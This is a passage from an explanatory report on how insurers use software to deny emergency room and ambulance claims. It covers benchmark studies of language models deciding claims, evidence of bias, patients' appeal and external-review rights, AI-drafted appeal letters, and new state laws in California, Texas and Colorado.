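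At these rates, 17,100 of every 100,000 denials would be reversed. If each reversal corrected an error, the minimum number of errors would be far higher than the 180 in the calculation based on the complaint. This does not confirm that nH Predict is wrong 90% of the time, because the figures cover many insurers and concern admission, while Lokken's dispute was about when to stop paying. UnitedHealth also says its coordinators stopped using the tool for prior authorization in May 2023, a year before these denials.

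Insurers denied an even larger share of requests for other care after a hospital stay. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post-Acute Care* reports denial rates of 65% for long-term care hospitals and 54% for inpatient rehabilitation. UnitedHealth says it does not use nH Predict in those settings, so an insurer can have a high denial rate without that model.

The only ambulance figures in these sources come from traditional Medicare, which requires prior authorization for repeated, scheduled, non-emergency trips. In fiscal year 2022, patients or ambulance companies appealed 19.6% of the denials for these trips and won 26.3% of the appeals, according to KFF. Coverage decisions for scheduled trips involve different questions from those for 911 calls, so these figures are of little use for estimating how often plans wrongly refuse to cover emergency transport.

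### How do language models perform on test claims?

Researchers can avoid the gaps in appeals data by writing claims with known answers. *InsClaimBench* (2026), from Fudan and Nanjing universities, tested six language models on 3,780 synthetic auto, property and health insurance claims. The researchers divided each claim into true-or-false questions about the policy and the facts, then used fixed logic to work out whether the insurer should pay and how much.

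The models made the right decision to pay or refuse on 74% to 80% of all claims, but on only 65% to 74% of medical claims. They got both the decision and the amount right 48% to 73% of the time. Four claims experts reviewed about a tenth of the claim families and averaged 96.8% accuracy on the decision. The experts could read the individual rules, but the models decided whether to pay without the text of those rules, so the comparison probably exaggerates the experts' advantage.

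The study also shows how small errors accumulate. The best model answered 95.5% of individual questions correctly but got every question right on only 36.9% of claims. A claim involved about 23 questions on average. If errors were independent, a model with 95.5% accuracy would answer all 23 correctly about 35% of the time, close to the actual result.

Depending on the model, between 48% and 67% of claims had the correct final decision but at least one wrong answer in the reasoning that led to it. If an explanation of benefits gives the wrong reason for a denial, the patient cannot easily address the correct one on appeal.

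The researchers also changed one fact at a time and checked whether the models updated their conclusions. When a change should have reversed a model's originally correct conclusion about eligibility, causation or coverage, the model failed to reverse it 29% to 40% of the time. An emergency claim can depend on a single fact, such as whether a patient with back pain could still feel their legs.

*χ-Bench* (Chen, Metelski and colleagues, 2026) set a more demanding test, asking AI agents to complete whole cases in a simulation of the software that US hospitals and insurers use, with a handbook of 1,290 documents. In the insurer's role, an agent had to take in a request, check it against the plan's policy, pass it through nurse and physician review, and issue a decision. The best agent completed 41.3% of these utilization review tasks. The best score across all tasks, which also included preparing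 requests for hospitals and managing patients' care, was 28.0%.

A review counted as a failure if the agent missed any required check, even if its coverage decision was right, so the agent's decision may have been right in some of the 58.7% of reviews it failed. Across all failed attempts, Chen and colleagues attributed 35.4% to errors of clinical reasoning, 23.3% to a required final step that the agent never took, 13.2% to failures to follow the written policy (mostly misread criteria), and only 0.8% to invented facts. The insurer's part of the test had just 25 cases, and the study had no full human comparison.

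Agents performed much worse when they had to handle a queue of cases. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed 32.0% of the utilization reviews when it received them one at a time, but only 2.7% when it received all 25 in one session, where it opened many cases but finished few. An insurer could avoid this problem by starting a new session for each claim, so the higher figure is a fairer measure of the model's ability.

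A study of missing information found errors in the patient's favor. *Assessing Eligibility for Anticancer Drug Health Insurance Reimbursement Using Large Language Models* (Seo, Kim and Kim, 2026) tested six models on 222 cases written from South Korea's rules on covering drugs for gynecologic cancers. A third of the patients qualified, a third did not, and a third had records too incomplete for a decision. The models scored between 77.9% and 88.7% overall.

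The models identified 93% to 99% of the eligible cases but only 45% to 70% of the incomplete ones. When they got an incomplete case wrong, they nearly always approved it instead of withholding judgment. GPT-5.4 approved 37 of the 74 incomplete cases. Seo and colleagues classed 196 of the 235 errors across all six models as filling gaps in the record with assumptions.

If a model treated an ambulance claim this way, it might approve a trip even though the crew's report was missing. That would help the patient, but the plan could be paying for a trip it did not have to cover. The study does not show that language models always lean toward approval, since a different prompt or set of rules could lead to wrongful denials instead.

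None of the three studies gives separate results for emergency room or ambulance claims. The studies also used models that developers have since improved on, and insurers may add checks that the studies did not test. The scores are useful as evidence of the kinds of mistake to look for, but not as error rates for the software insurers use today.

### Evidence of bias

A model can be accurate on average and still make more mistakes about some groups of patients. In *Disparities in AI-Based Prior Authorization for Head and Neck Reconstruction*, Wu, Shanmugam and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, to act as an insurer's medical reviewer. Every simulated patient had the same tongue cancer, and only personal details such as age, race, income and substance use varied. The model had to approve either a skin graft or a more complex and expensive reconstruction using tissue from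 the forearm.

The table shows how often the model approved the more expensive operation in 100 runs for each patient profile:

| Race or ethnicity in the prompt | Man aged 30 | Man aged 60 | Person aged 30 with high socioeconomic status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | 73% | 48% | 40% |
| White | 60% | 49% | 24% |
| Hispanic | 36% | 38% | 34% |
| Black | 30% | 44% | 57% |

The gaps among 30-year-old men are far too large to be chance. But the results don't consistently support Wu and colleagues' conclusion that the model favored Asian and white patients. When the prompt described 30-year-olds as having high socioeconomic status, the model approved the expensive operation most often for Black patients. Its decisions depended on details that should not have mattered, in ways an insurer would find hard to predict.

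The model's explanations never included race or sex as a reason, and some described race as irrelevant even though the model's approvals varied by race.

Most of the differences disappeared when Wu and colleagues added details about the tumor, and approval of the expensive operation rose to between 98% and 100% for every combination of age, sex, race and socioeconomic status they tested. But the new prompt also stated that this operation should give better results, which made the answer fairly obvious. Even then, the model approved it for only 60% of patients who used illegal drugs and 77% of those who drank heavily, compared with 100% of patients who did neither and did not smoke. Some of that gap could reflect real medical concerns, such as poor wound healing, although the model cited poor healing both for and against the operation.

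The result is a reason not to decide emergency claims from limited information. A program given the chest-pain patient's age, ZIP code and reflux diagnosis, but not the triage notes, has little medical evidence to outweigh the personal details.

Bias can also come from what developers train a model to predict. KFF describes a study of algorithms that used health care costs as a proxy for health care needs. The algorithms greatly underestimated the needs of Black patients, who often have lower costs because they have less access to care. If two patients are equally ill but only one can get to a specialist, the other costs less. A model could therefore predict both patients' costs correctly and still be wrong about who needs more care.

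Unequal use of appeals could have a similar effect. A model trained on past decisions treats unchallenged denials as correct, so it would be more likely to wrongly deny claims from patients like those who seldom appeal.

Outsiders can rarely check the accuracy of automated coverage decisions. Mello and colleagues' brief for Stanford's AI institute, HAI, reports that many insurers do not document how accurate their models are or test them for bias.

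### Human reviewers also make mistakes

Software can make errors and still improve on the existing process, so the error rate of human reviewers matters too. Even careful experts sometimes disagree. In *InsClaimBench*, pairs of claims experts gave the same answer to about 91% of the questions. In the Korean study, a utilization review nurse and the cancer specialists initially agreed on 95% of cases.

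Reviewers at insurance companies may do worse. Stanford Law School's *When AI Algorithms Decide Whether Your Insurance Will Cover Your Care* warns that they may lack the time, expertise and incentives to check an AI recommendation properly. A study would have to measure the error rate of reviewers and software together, because a reviewer who accepts every recommendation adds no accuracy.

The best evidence on real denials comes from a 2022 audit of Medicare Advantage by the same federal inspector general. OIG took random samples of 250 prior authorization denials and 250 payment denials that 15 large insurers issued in one week of June 2019. Coding experts reviewed every case, and doctors examined the medical records in some. After the auditors removed ineligible cases, 247 prior authorization denials and 183 payment denials remained, according to a legal analysis co-written by Arushi Pandya.

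The auditors found that 13% of the denied prior authorization requests met Medicare's coverage rules, and 18% of the denied payment requests met the coverage and billing rules. The payment denials are closer to a refused emergency bill because the patient has already had the care. OIG attributed most of the payment errors to human mistakes in manual reviews, such as overlooking a document, and to systems that insurers had not programmed or updated correctly.

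The audit shows that the overturn rate on appeal can differ greatly from the error rate among all denials. In 2019, Medicare Advantage members and providers appealed 7.5% of prior authorization denials and won more than 80% of those appeals, according to KFF. The audit found that 13% of denials were wrong in a random sample that included denials nobody had appealed. The two results are compatible because the overturned denials made up only about 6% of all denials.

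### What a random audit could show

An insurer or regulator could use the same method on automated emergency denials. Suppose independent reviewers check 400 randomly chosen denials against the full medical records and find that 40 are wrong. The estimated error rate is 10%. The usual 95% margin of error for a proportion *p* in a random sample of *n* cases is about 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), which here is 1.96 × √(0.1 × 0.9/400), or about 3 percentage points.

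The true rate is therefore probably between 7% and 13%, which would mean 7,000 to 13,000 wrong denials if the plan had issued 100,000. The 200 appeals in the earlier example left a much wider range, from 180 to 99,980. A plan with a million denials would not need a much larger sample, because the margin depends mainly on the number of files reviewed. Halving the margin from 3 percentage points to 1.5 would take 1,600 files.

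The same formula gives a margin of about 6 points for the inspector general's 18% figure for payment denials, and about 4 points for the 13% figure for prior authorization denials. Both margins are approximate because the auditors sampled separately from different groups of denials.

A sample of all denials may contain too few emergency claims to estimate their error rate. If 5% of a plan's denials were for emergency visits, a sample of 400 would include about 20 of them, and two errors among those 20 would be a poor basis for estimating the true rate. To measure error rates for emergency and ambulance denials, auditors would need a separate sample of each. They would also need to sample approved claims to find wrongful approvals and to calculate the share of valid claims that the software denies.

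The margin of error accounts for random sampling but not for reviewers' mistakes. Suppose 10% of denials are wrong, and reviewers misjudge 5% of both the wrongful and the correct denials. They would correctly label 9.5% of all denials as wrong and mistakenly label another 4.5% as wrong, for a measured error rate of 14%. Reviewing more files would not fix this overestimate. Having two people judge each file independently and then resolve their disagreements, as the reviewers did for the Korean cases, would catch some of the mistakes.

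## How can a patient appeal a denied emergency or ambulance claim?

To get a denial reversed, a patient usually has to appeal. Members of most private plans can ask the plan to reconsider (an internal appeal), then ask an independent organization to decide (an external review), and finally sue. The internal appeal is free, and the external review is free or nearly free.

Two federal rules govern these appeals. The Labor Department's rule for private employers' plans, in eCFR's *Claims procedure*, sets the notice requirements and deadlines for internal appeals. An Affordable Care Act rule, which CustomsMobile reproduces from title 45 of the federal regulations, extends those procedures to individual policies and adds external review. Grandfathered plans are exempt from most of the Affordable Care Act rule, but their members can still get external review of disputes over out-of-network emergency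 care and air ambulances.

### What the denial notice must contain

A claim for an emergency visit normally counts as "post-service" because the patient did not need approval beforehand. The plan has 30 days to notify the patient of a denial. If the plan needs more time for reasons outside its control, it can take 15 more days, as long as it tells the patient before the first 30 days end. If it needs information from the patient, it must describe what is missing and give the patient at least 45 days to send it.

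These 30 days start when the claim arrives, even if it is incomplete. The separate deadline for paying an out-of-network provider starts only once the plan has a "clean claim." A plan that is waiting for the hospital's records may have to send the patient a decision, or a notice of delay, before any payment to the hospital is due.

Patients can appeal any refusal to pay all or part of a benefit, including when a plan pays an emergency claim as ordinary out-of-network care. In that case, the explanation of benefits will show a payment and may not look like a denial.

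The rules at issue in the UMR case require the notice to give the specific reason, the plan provision and any internal guideline behind the denial, though the plan can offer a free copy of the guideline instead. The notice must also list any further information that could change the decision, include the denial code with its meaning, and describe the standard the plan applied. If the plan decided the care was not medically necessary, it must explain its clinical reasoning or offer to do so. The notice does not have to include the diagnosis and treatment codes, but the plan must provide them on request.

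A patient who gets a vague denial notice can write to the plan and ask which provision, guideline and codes it used. Asking for the codes does not count as an appeal or extend the deadline for filing one.

### Can the patient find out whether software made the decision?

The patient can ask for free copies of everything "relevant" to the claim. The eCFR defines this as including anything submitted, considered or generated during the decision, whether or not the plan relied on it. It also includes the plan's policy on the denied benefit for the patient's diagnosis.

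Neither federal rule mentions software, but read literally, both seem to cover much of what an automated system uses and produces. A list of accepted diagnosis codes is an internal rule, and a claim's risk score is information the plan generated while deciding that claim. A log of who opened the file, and when, may also qualify. A plan could reply that its source code, or a model it rents from another company, is not a record of the claim. KFF notes that no federal guidance has yet explained what a "full and fair" review means when a plan uses AI.

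A patient can ask whether a program selected, scored or denied the claim, what information the program used, and whether anyone read the medical record before the denial. The plan must identify any medical expert whose advice it obtained, even if it did not follow the advice. If the plan names nobody, that suggests no clinician took part in the first decision.

Some states go further. Utah, for example, requires companies to tell each member if they use AI in utilization review, according to KFF. Such laws generally do not apply to self-insured plans. Without such a law, or a denial letter that names the program, a patient may never know for certain whether AI was used.

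A patient can win an appeal over chest pain without proving that software alone denied the claim, because the appeal depends on the symptoms. That proof is more useful in a complaint to a regulator or a lawsuit about the plan's methods.

### The internal appeal

The patient has at least 180 days after receiving the denial to appeal, generally in writing. Someone else, such as a relative or doctor, can appeal on the patient's behalf, though the plan may ask for written authorization. Some states have a consumer assistance program that can file the appeal, according to CMS's *Internal Claims and Appeals and the External Review Process Overview* (2025), a training guide for people who help consumers. If the hospital offers to appeal, the patient should ask whether it will act as the patient's representative, because the plan may then count the hospital's appeal as the patient's own.

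The phrase "full and fair review" comes from ERISA, which the Labor Department quoted in the Federal Register's *Employee Retirement Income Security Act of 1974 Rules and Regulations for Administration* (2000). In practice, the plan has to consider everything the patient sends, including evidence it did not have the first time, and decide the claim again without deferring to its earlier decision.

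The person who decides the appeal cannot be the one who denied the claim or that person's subordinate. If the denial involved medical judgment, the decision-maker must consult a licensed health professional who has suitable training and did not advise on the original decision. The plan may not base anyone's pay or promotion on how likely they are to support denials.

The rules do not expressly forbid a plan from using software on appeal. But the health professional must be an "individual," so a plan would break the rule if it let a program decide an appeal about medical judgment with no clinician involved. A dispute over whether a visit was an emergency appears to involve medical judgment. The Affordable Care Act rule treats it that way in its section on external review, and the same should hold for the plan's internal appeal, which comes first.

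The rule does not set a minimum time for the consultation or require the professional to be an emergency physician, so the plan could technically comply by asking a doctor to spend a minute on the file. The patient's best protection is a short letter that puts the decisive facts first and cites the record page for each.

If the plan finds new evidence or a new reason to deny the claim, it must send this to the patient for free and give them time to reply. For example, a plan that first called the visit a non-emergency cannot switch to a different reason in its final letter without warning.

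An employer plan can require one or two appeals. It must decide a single appeal within 60 days of receiving it, or each of two appeals within 30 days. Individual policies can have only one level of appeal.

If a plan breaks these rules, the patient may go straight to external review or to court without completing the plan's internal appeal, unless the violation was minor, harmless, justified, and part of a good-faith exchange of information. This exception does not apply if the violation is part of a pattern, and an automated system that produces one defective notice has probably produced thousands. Skipping the internal appeal is still risky because, if a reviewer or judge decides that the exception applies, the patient loses time and has to go back and appeal to the plan.

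### Which evidence answers which reason?

The right evidence depends on why the plan denied the claim. Much of it is in records that the plan may never have requested:

| Reason for the denial | Evidence that answers it |
|---|---|
| The visit was not an emergency | Triage notes, symptoms and vital signs on arrival, the dangers the doctor considered, and the patient's own account |
| The plan excludes the service | The plan document's section on emergency care, and a request for the exact exclusion |
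| The patient had no prior authorization | The federal ban on requiring it for emergency services |
| The patient could have traveled by car | The ambulance crew's report, including symptoms, heart monitoring and treatment on the way |
| The ambulance passed a nearer hospital | The crew's reason, and proof that the nearer hospital was full or lacked the right care |
| A helicopter or plane was unnecessary | The referring doctor's reasons, and door-to-door times by road and air |
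| The code is missing or wrong | A corrected claim from the hospital or ambulance company |

The chest-pain patient's strongest evidence comes from before the diagnosis. The letter could describe when the pain began, how it felt, and what the patient feared and why, and cite the triage notes that recorded the same symptoms. A family member who saw the patient could add a short statement. One sentence about the normal heart test is enough, because the result came later.

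The plan usually applies a stricter test to ambulance claims than to emergency room claims, so it is better not to reuse the emergency room argument in the ambulance appeal. The patient should request the insurer's ambulance criteria and match the crew's observations to each one. A letter from the emergency doctor about the danger of driving with unexplained chest pain would also help.

A coding mistake may not need an appeal. If the ambulance company reversed the trip's origin and destination, it can correct the claim faster than the patient can appeal. The patient should still keep track of the 180-day appeal deadline in case the correction fails.

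### When can an independent reviewer decide?

External review covers disputes that involve medical judgment or compliance with the No Surprises Act, but not disputes about eligibility for the plan or purely about what the contract means.

The Affordable Care Act rule includes an example close to the chest-pain case. In it, a plan decides that a patient's treatment in an out-of-network emergency room was not an emergency service and charges the patient more. The patient can get an external review because the decision involved both medical judgment and compliance with the Act. CMS says disputes over whether a hospital coded the care correctly can also qualify for external review.

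Ground ambulance claims are harder to classify because the No Surprises Act does not cover them. A denial because the patient could have gone by car should qualify as a medical judgment. A dispute over whether a nearer hospital could have treated the patient probably should too. But if the plan agrees that the trip was necessary and approves less than the ambulance company charged, the patient may have no right to external review of the balance.

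Under the federal process, the external reviewer, not the plan, decides whether a dispute involves medical judgment. The plan screens each request first, but only to check whether the patient was covered, whether the denial was about eligibility for the plan, whether the patient has finished the internal appeal, and whether the forms are complete. Rejecting an ambulance dispute as "not medical" at this stage would go beyond those checks.

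Fully insured plans usually follow their state's external review process. The U.S. Code also requires external review for self-insured plans that are not subject to state insurance law, and these generally use the federal process. Patients have four months after receiving the final denial to request a federal review, and at least four months to request a state review. Neither process has a minimum claim size. The federal process is free, while some states may charge a fee of up to $25, which they must refund if the patient wins.

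A self-insured plan under the federal process hires the review organizations itself, which looks like a conflict of interest. To limit this, the rule requires the plan to contract with at least three accredited organizations, assign cases among them in rotation or by another unbiased method, and never reward them for supporting denials. State processes go further and let neither the insurer nor the patient choose the reviewer.

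The reviewer considers the medical records, the treating doctor's recommendation, the plan's terms and medical guidelines, and is not bound by the plan's earlier decisions. The patient has ten business days to send more evidence in the federal process and at least five in a state process. If the plan fails to send its documents on time, a reviewer in the federal process may rule for the patient for that reason alone.

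The reviewer must decide within 45 days of receiving the request. If the patient wins, the plan must accept the decision and pay immediately. The decision generally binds the patient too, though they may still have a right to go to court.

Patients who received emergency services and are still in the hospital can use a faster process, which has a 72-hour limit. It would help if a plan refused to cover the rest of a stay, but not with a bill that arrives after the patient has gone home.

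### The chest-pain patient's two appeals

Suppose the patient goes to the emergency room by ambulance on January 4, 2027, and belongs to a self-insured PPO plan with one level of internal appeal. The plan denies the $8,000 hospital claim as a non-emergency and the $2,400 ambulance claim because the patient could have gone by car. Each claim has its own clock:

| Date in 2027 | Hospital claim | Ambulance claim |
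|---|---|---|
| January 15 | Plan receives the claim | |
| February 8 | | Plan receives the claim |
| February 12 | Denial reaches the patient | |
| March 12 | | Denial reaches the patient |
| March 15 | Plan receives the appeal, with triage notes | |
| April 12 | | Plan receives the appeal, with the crew's report |
| May 14 | Plan's deadline; it reverses the denial | |
| June 11 | | Plan's deadline; it upholds the denial |
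| June 14 | | Final denial reaches the patient |
| June 21 | | Plan receives the request for external review |
| June 29 | | Reviewer receives the case |
| August 13 | | Reviewer's deadline; it reverses the denial |

The patient could have appealed the hospital claim as late as August 11 and the ambulance claim as late as September 8, and could have requested external review as late as October 14. A patient who used every available day on the ambulance claim might not get a decision until May 2028.

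If the plan then recognizes the full ambulance charge, the patient owes a total of $2,644 ($2,164 for the hospital and $480 for the ambulance), compared with $10,400 in bills without the appeals. The external reviewer may not be able to decide how much of the ambulance charge the plan should recognize, so the patient could win the review and still face a balance bill.

The appeal rules bind the plan but not the hospital or the ambulance company, so bills may keep arriving for seven months. The patient can send both billing offices copies of the appeals and ask them to put the accounts on hold. The patient can also send the external reviewer the plan's May decision on the hospital claim. That decision is evidence that the plan accepted the patient's account of the symptoms, though it does not prove that the ambulance was necessary.

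### What can a lawsuit recover?

A member of a private employer's plan can sue for unpaid benefits under ERISA, normally after completing the plan's required internal appeals. The Labor Department's rule does not require patients to go through a state's external review before suing. But external review is usually the better choice for a single emergency bill, since it costs little and the reviewer does not have to defer to the plan's decision.

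A judge reviewing a denied claim may have to defer to the plan's decision. Under the Supreme Court's ruling in *Firestone Tire & Rubber Co. v. Bruch* (1989), a court decides the claim afresh unless the plan gives its administrator discretion to interpret the terms and decide claims. Many plans do, and the judge then asks only whether the decision was reasonable, so a patient can lose even if the judge would have approved the claim. In *Metropolitan Life Insurance Co. v. Glenn* (2008), the Court told judges to consider the conflict of interest that arises when the same company decides and pays claims.

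A court's deference to the plan's decision matters more for ambulance claims than for emergency room claims, because reasonable reviewers may differ on whether the patient could have traveled safely by car. For emergency room claims, the prudent layperson standard is federal law, and a patient could argue that a plan's discretion to interpret its own terms does not let it reinterpret a statute. The patient also has a better argument against deference if the plan seriously broke the appeal rules. Under the Affordable Care Act rule, the claim then counts as denied "without the exercise of discretion," so the judge has little to defer to.

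Courts that defer to a plan generally consider only the evidence the plan had when it decided. A judge may not look at triage notes that a patient first submits at trial, so patients should include all important evidence with the internal appeal.

A member who wins an ERISA lawsuit can recover the unpaid benefit, and the judge may award lawyers' fees. ERISA does not provide punitive damages or compensation for distress, and *Aetna Health Inc. v. Davila* (2004) prevents members from avoiding this limit by suing over the denial under state law. In the hospital dispute, a wrongful refusal costs the patient an extra $5,836, which would pay for less than 15 hours of a lawyer's time at $400 an hour.

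When a denial is overturned, the plan mostly pays what it already owed, and it keeps the money whenever a patient gives up, so it has little financial reason to avoid wrongful denials. A member who wants to change the plan's methods needs a different legal claim, such as the fiduciary claim against Cigna over its PxDx review system.

People with individual policies are not subject to ERISA and can use state law, which in some states allows damages beyond the unpaid bill.

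Employer plans can also set their own deadline for lawsuits, as long as it is reasonable, under *Heimeshoff v. Hartford Life & Accident Insurance Co.* (2013). The Labor Department requires disability plans to print the deadline date in the final denial but does not require this of health plans, so their members have to look for it in the plan document.

### Where to complain

A complaint asks a government agency to look into the plan or provider. It can run alongside an appeal but does not replace one, and neither federal rule pauses the 180 days while an agency investigates. The right agency depends on the type of plan and the problem:

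| Plan or problem | Where to complain |
|---|---|
| Individual policy or fully insured employer plan | State insurance department |
| Private employer's self-insured plan | US Labor Department |
| State or local government's self-insured plan | CMS |
| Surprise bill for emergency care or an air ambulance | No Surprises Help Desk, run by CMS |
| Balance bill for a ground ambulance | State insurance department or attorney general |

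Members who do not know whether their plan is self-insured can ask their employer's benefits office. Labor Department advisers also answer questions about employer plans at 1-866-444-3272, according to the department's guide to the claims rule, *Group Health and Disability Plans Benefit Claims Procedure Regulation*.

The No Surprises Help Desk takes complaints about providers as well as plans. A complaint could help the chest-pain patient if the hospital demanded the full $8,000 after the plan wrongly called the visit a non-emergency. It is unlikely to help with the ground ambulance bill.

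An agency might not resolve an individual dispute, but complaints can reveal a pattern that no single patient could see. If fifty members complain that a plan refused to cover a visit for reflux, the regulator has a reason to ask for the plan's list of codes.

### Why so few people appeal

Confusing benefit statements are one reason so few people appeal. PBS's *How patients are using AI to fight back against denied insurance claims* also cites an appeals process that is too long or too confusing.

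Appealing is harder after an emergency because each separate bill can be denied, and each denial has its own deadline and requires its own evidence. The patient may also still be ill when the notices arrive.

An appeal is usually worth filing for a large bill. Even a one-in-three chance of saving $5,836 is worth about $1,945 on average, and the appeal takes perhaps a day of work. The same chance of recovering $100 is worth about $33, so many people would reasonably not appeal. A plan that wrongly denies many small amounts will therefore face fewer appeals than one that wrongly denies the same number of large amounts. Some patients have no reason to appeal because an in-network provider has agreed not to bill them for the denied amount.

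### Can AI write the appeal?

Several services now use AI to make appeals easier. Counterforce Health, a North Carolina nonprofit, has a free assistant that analyzes the denial letter, searches the patient's policy and medical research, and drafts an appeal letter, according to an article by Anna Claire Vollers. Sheer Health, a company, uses AI and people to explain bills for free, and charges patients to handle disputes. Claimable, founded in 2023, generates appeal letters with a language model trained on insurance law, legal precedents and medical literature, and sends them to the insurer, according to PYMNTS's *Insurance Denials Meet Their Match in AI-Powered Appeals*.

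Research on such letters mostly concerns planned care. *Quality assessment of large language model–generated prior authorization letters in nephrology* examined 29 letters that ChatGPT-5 wrote to request kidney treatments. The clinical reasoning was strong in 26, and only one letter contained a false statement. In that letter, the model cited a trial of an unrelated anemia drug to support a request for a drug that controls phosphate. Six letters had incorrect diagnosis codes.

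Citations are a known weakness of appeal letters written by language models. In *Large Language Models to Help Appeal Denied Radiotherapy Services* (2024), physicians judged that letters from three commercial models would speed up appeals, but every model tested was poor at supporting its claims with real and relevant research. *Evaluating the Citation Accuracy of ChatGPT-5* checked a newer model's references on orthopedic guidelines against a medical database and found that only 49.34% were correct in every detail. Some of the errors may have been trivial, since a small typing mistake counted the same as a badly wrong reference. But the study did not check whether the correctly cited papers supported the model's claims, so the share of useful citations could be even lower.

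An emergency appeal depends less on medical research than on what the patient felt and what the staff recorded, so an invented symptom would do more damage than a bad citation. If the appeal letter describes pain spreading to the left arm but the triage notes do not mention it, the reviewer has a reason to doubt the rest. In the Korean study of cancer drug coverage, language models often filled gaps in a patient's record with assumptions, and a model could do the same with a vague account of chest pain. The patient should check every statement in the letter against the records before signing it.

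*AI-Generated Prior Authorization Letters* (2026) found that the letters had strong clinical content but weak administrative detail. The researchers deliberately left each insurer's denial criteria out of the prompt, and the models differed most in how much information about those criteria they had from training. A patient can supply the criteria, because the plan must provide them on request. Giving the model those criteria, the denial notice, the triage notes and the ambulance crew's report should produce a better letter than asking it to appeal "a denied ER bill."

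KFF warns that HIPAA, the federal health privacy law, may not protect medical records that a patient uploads to an app, because the law applies to health plans and providers but not to technology companies. Removing names, account numbers and unrelated medical history before uploading would reduce the privacy risk.

Researchers have also tested models on appeals of denials, rather than requests for approval. *Decreasing Administrative Effort Related to Non-Approval of Image-guidED Procedures* (McCarthy, Ramalingam and colleagues, 2026) tested four models on writing appeal letters for one simulated radiology case. But these studies graded letters and citations, not the results of real appeals, so they cannot show whether patients who use AI win more often. The tools may help most by getting more people to appeal. If a tool cut the work of an appeal from a day to an hour, patients would have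 reason to dispute much smaller bills, and plans could no longer count on most of them giving up.

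## What have lawmakers and regulators required?

The appeal rules apply to a denial no matter how the plan reached it. Since 2024, states have also passed laws about the software, mostly to stop insurers from letting a program decide on its own that care was medically unnecessary. More than a dozen states now have rules for AI in coverage decisions, according to *AI health insurance laws* (2026), an article by RISE, which organizes health insurance conferences.

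These laws may do little for the chest-pain patient. Several cover only prior authorization, which a plan cannot require for emergency care. Most cover only denials on medical grounds, and the laws generally do not apply to self-insured plans.

### California: a licensed professional has to decide

California's SB 1120 took effect on January 1, 2025, according to the law firm Proskauer's alert *This New Year, California Imposes Guardrails on the Use of AI*. The law covers health insurers and "health care service plans," which California regulates separately. Its text, in the AI law archive AGORA's *California SB 1120* (2024), bars an "artificial intelligence, algorithm, or other software tool" from denying, delaying or modifying care based even partly on medical necessity.

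This wording is broad enough to cover a simple list of diagnosis codes. Cigna has argued that PxDx is neither AI nor an algorithm, but an insurer could hardly argue that a program like PxDx is not a software tool.

California already required a licensed professional to make denials on medical grounds, which is the rule at issue in the PxDx case. SB 1120 also requires that professional to consider the provider's recommendation, the patient's clinical history "as applicable," and the patient's individual circumstances. The software must use individual clinical information and may not base its determination solely on group data. A model that scored the chest-pain claim only by what happened to other reflux patients would break this rule.

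A doctor who approved a batch of denials from the codes alone would struggle to meet this standard. But the law sets no minimum review time, and an insurer could use the words "as applicable" to argue that a patient's history was irrelevant to a particular claim.

SB 1120 expressly covers reviews after treatment. The insurer must explain a denial in writing, including its criteria and clinical reasons. Its letter to the hospital or doctor must also name the professional responsible for the denial and give a direct telephone number. A patient who wants to know whether anyone read the triage notes can ask the hospital for that letter.

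Insurers must have written policies, available to anyone on request, that describe how they use and oversee the software. They must periodically review its performance and let regulators inspect it. The regulator can penalize health care service plans for each violation.

### Texas: no automated denials, "wholly or partly"

The Texas Legislature's *An Act relating to the use of certain automated systems*, or SB 815, uses stricter wording. It bars utilization review companies from letting an automated decision system make an "adverse determination," the state's term for a denial on medical grounds, "wholly or partly." The act passed the Senate 30–0 and the House 116–13, and it applies to plans issued or renewed from January 1, 2026.

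An automated decision system is an algorithm that uses "data-based analytics" to make, suggest or recommend a decision. A predictive model clearly fits this definition. A fixed list of codes probably does too, though an insurer could argue that comparing two codes is not analytics.

The meaning of "partly" is less clear. An earlier version of the Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 815* would have barred insurers from using a system "in any way" to suggest, recommend or assist in making a denial. Legislators removed those words, so an insurer could argue that a program may recommend a denial as long as a doctor makes it. A patient could reply that a doctor who follows the recommendation has let the program make part of the decision.

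The act also permits software for fraud detection and "administrative support," a term it does not define. An insurer might use that term to describe a program that sorts emergency claims by diagnosis and sends some of them to a doctor.

An older provision in the Texas *Insurance Code* may protect patients more clearly. It lets reviewers use screening criteria only to decide whether to approve treatment, and requires them to refer a possible denial to a physician or other suitable provider. Under this rule, an insurer could use a list of codes to approve claims but not to deny them. However, the provision refers to "requested treatment," which fits prior authorization better than a bill for a completed emergency visit.

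The rest of the Texas law does apply to such bills, because it defines utilization review to include retrospective review, and an adverse determination can concern care the patient has already received. The denial notice must now both describe the screening criteria and give their source, where previously either was enough, but it does not have to mention AI.

### Colorado: records of what the software did

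Colorado's HB26-1139 bars insurers from basing a medical-necessity denial "solely on the output" of an AI system (Colorado General Assembly, *Concerning the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Health Care*, 2026). A competent licensed professional must review and approve the denial, and someone must check the plan's terms. The bill passed 47–15 in the House and 32–3 in the Senate, and the governor signed it on June 2, 2026 (Colorado General Assembly, *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Health Care*, 2026). It takes effect on January 1, 2027.

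The act requires the AI system to use the patient's individual clinical information, but does not list what the human reviewer must read. A reviewer could therefore rely on the system's summary of the chest-pain patient's record. California, by contrast, requires the reviewer to consider the patient's circumstances directly.

Colorado requires better records than the other two states. The system must produce and keep audit logs that demonstrate compliance, and the insurer must tell regulators where in the process it uses AI and whether a human has to approve denials. These disclosures do not go to patients. The act does not specify that the logs must record when a reviewer opened and closed each file, a detail that could settle disputes like the one over Cigna's 1.2-second review time.

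Two of the act's terms could limit its application to emergency claims. The act regulates only an "artificial intelligence system," which another Colorado statute defines, so a plan might argue that a fixed list of codes is exempt. The act also does not define utilization review, so whether it covers claims reviewed after care depends on other Colorado law. Its references to a "requesting provider" fit prior authorization best.

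| | California SB 1120 | Texas SB 815 and existing code | Colorado HB26-1139 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human decision | Only a licensed professional may deny care on medical grounds | Software may not make any part of a medical denial | A licensed professional must approve a medical denial |
| Individual facts | Software and reviewer must consider them | Reviewer must allow for special circumstances | Software must consider them |
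| Disclosure of software use | In policies open to the public | None specific to AI | To regulators |
| Periodic testing | Required | Not required for the software | Required |
| Regulator access | Inspection | Audit at any time | Audit logs and written disclosures |
| Claims reviewed after care | Covered | Covered | Not settled by the act |
| Administrative denials | Not covered | Not covered | Human-approval rule does not cover them |

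### The other laws of 2025 and 2026

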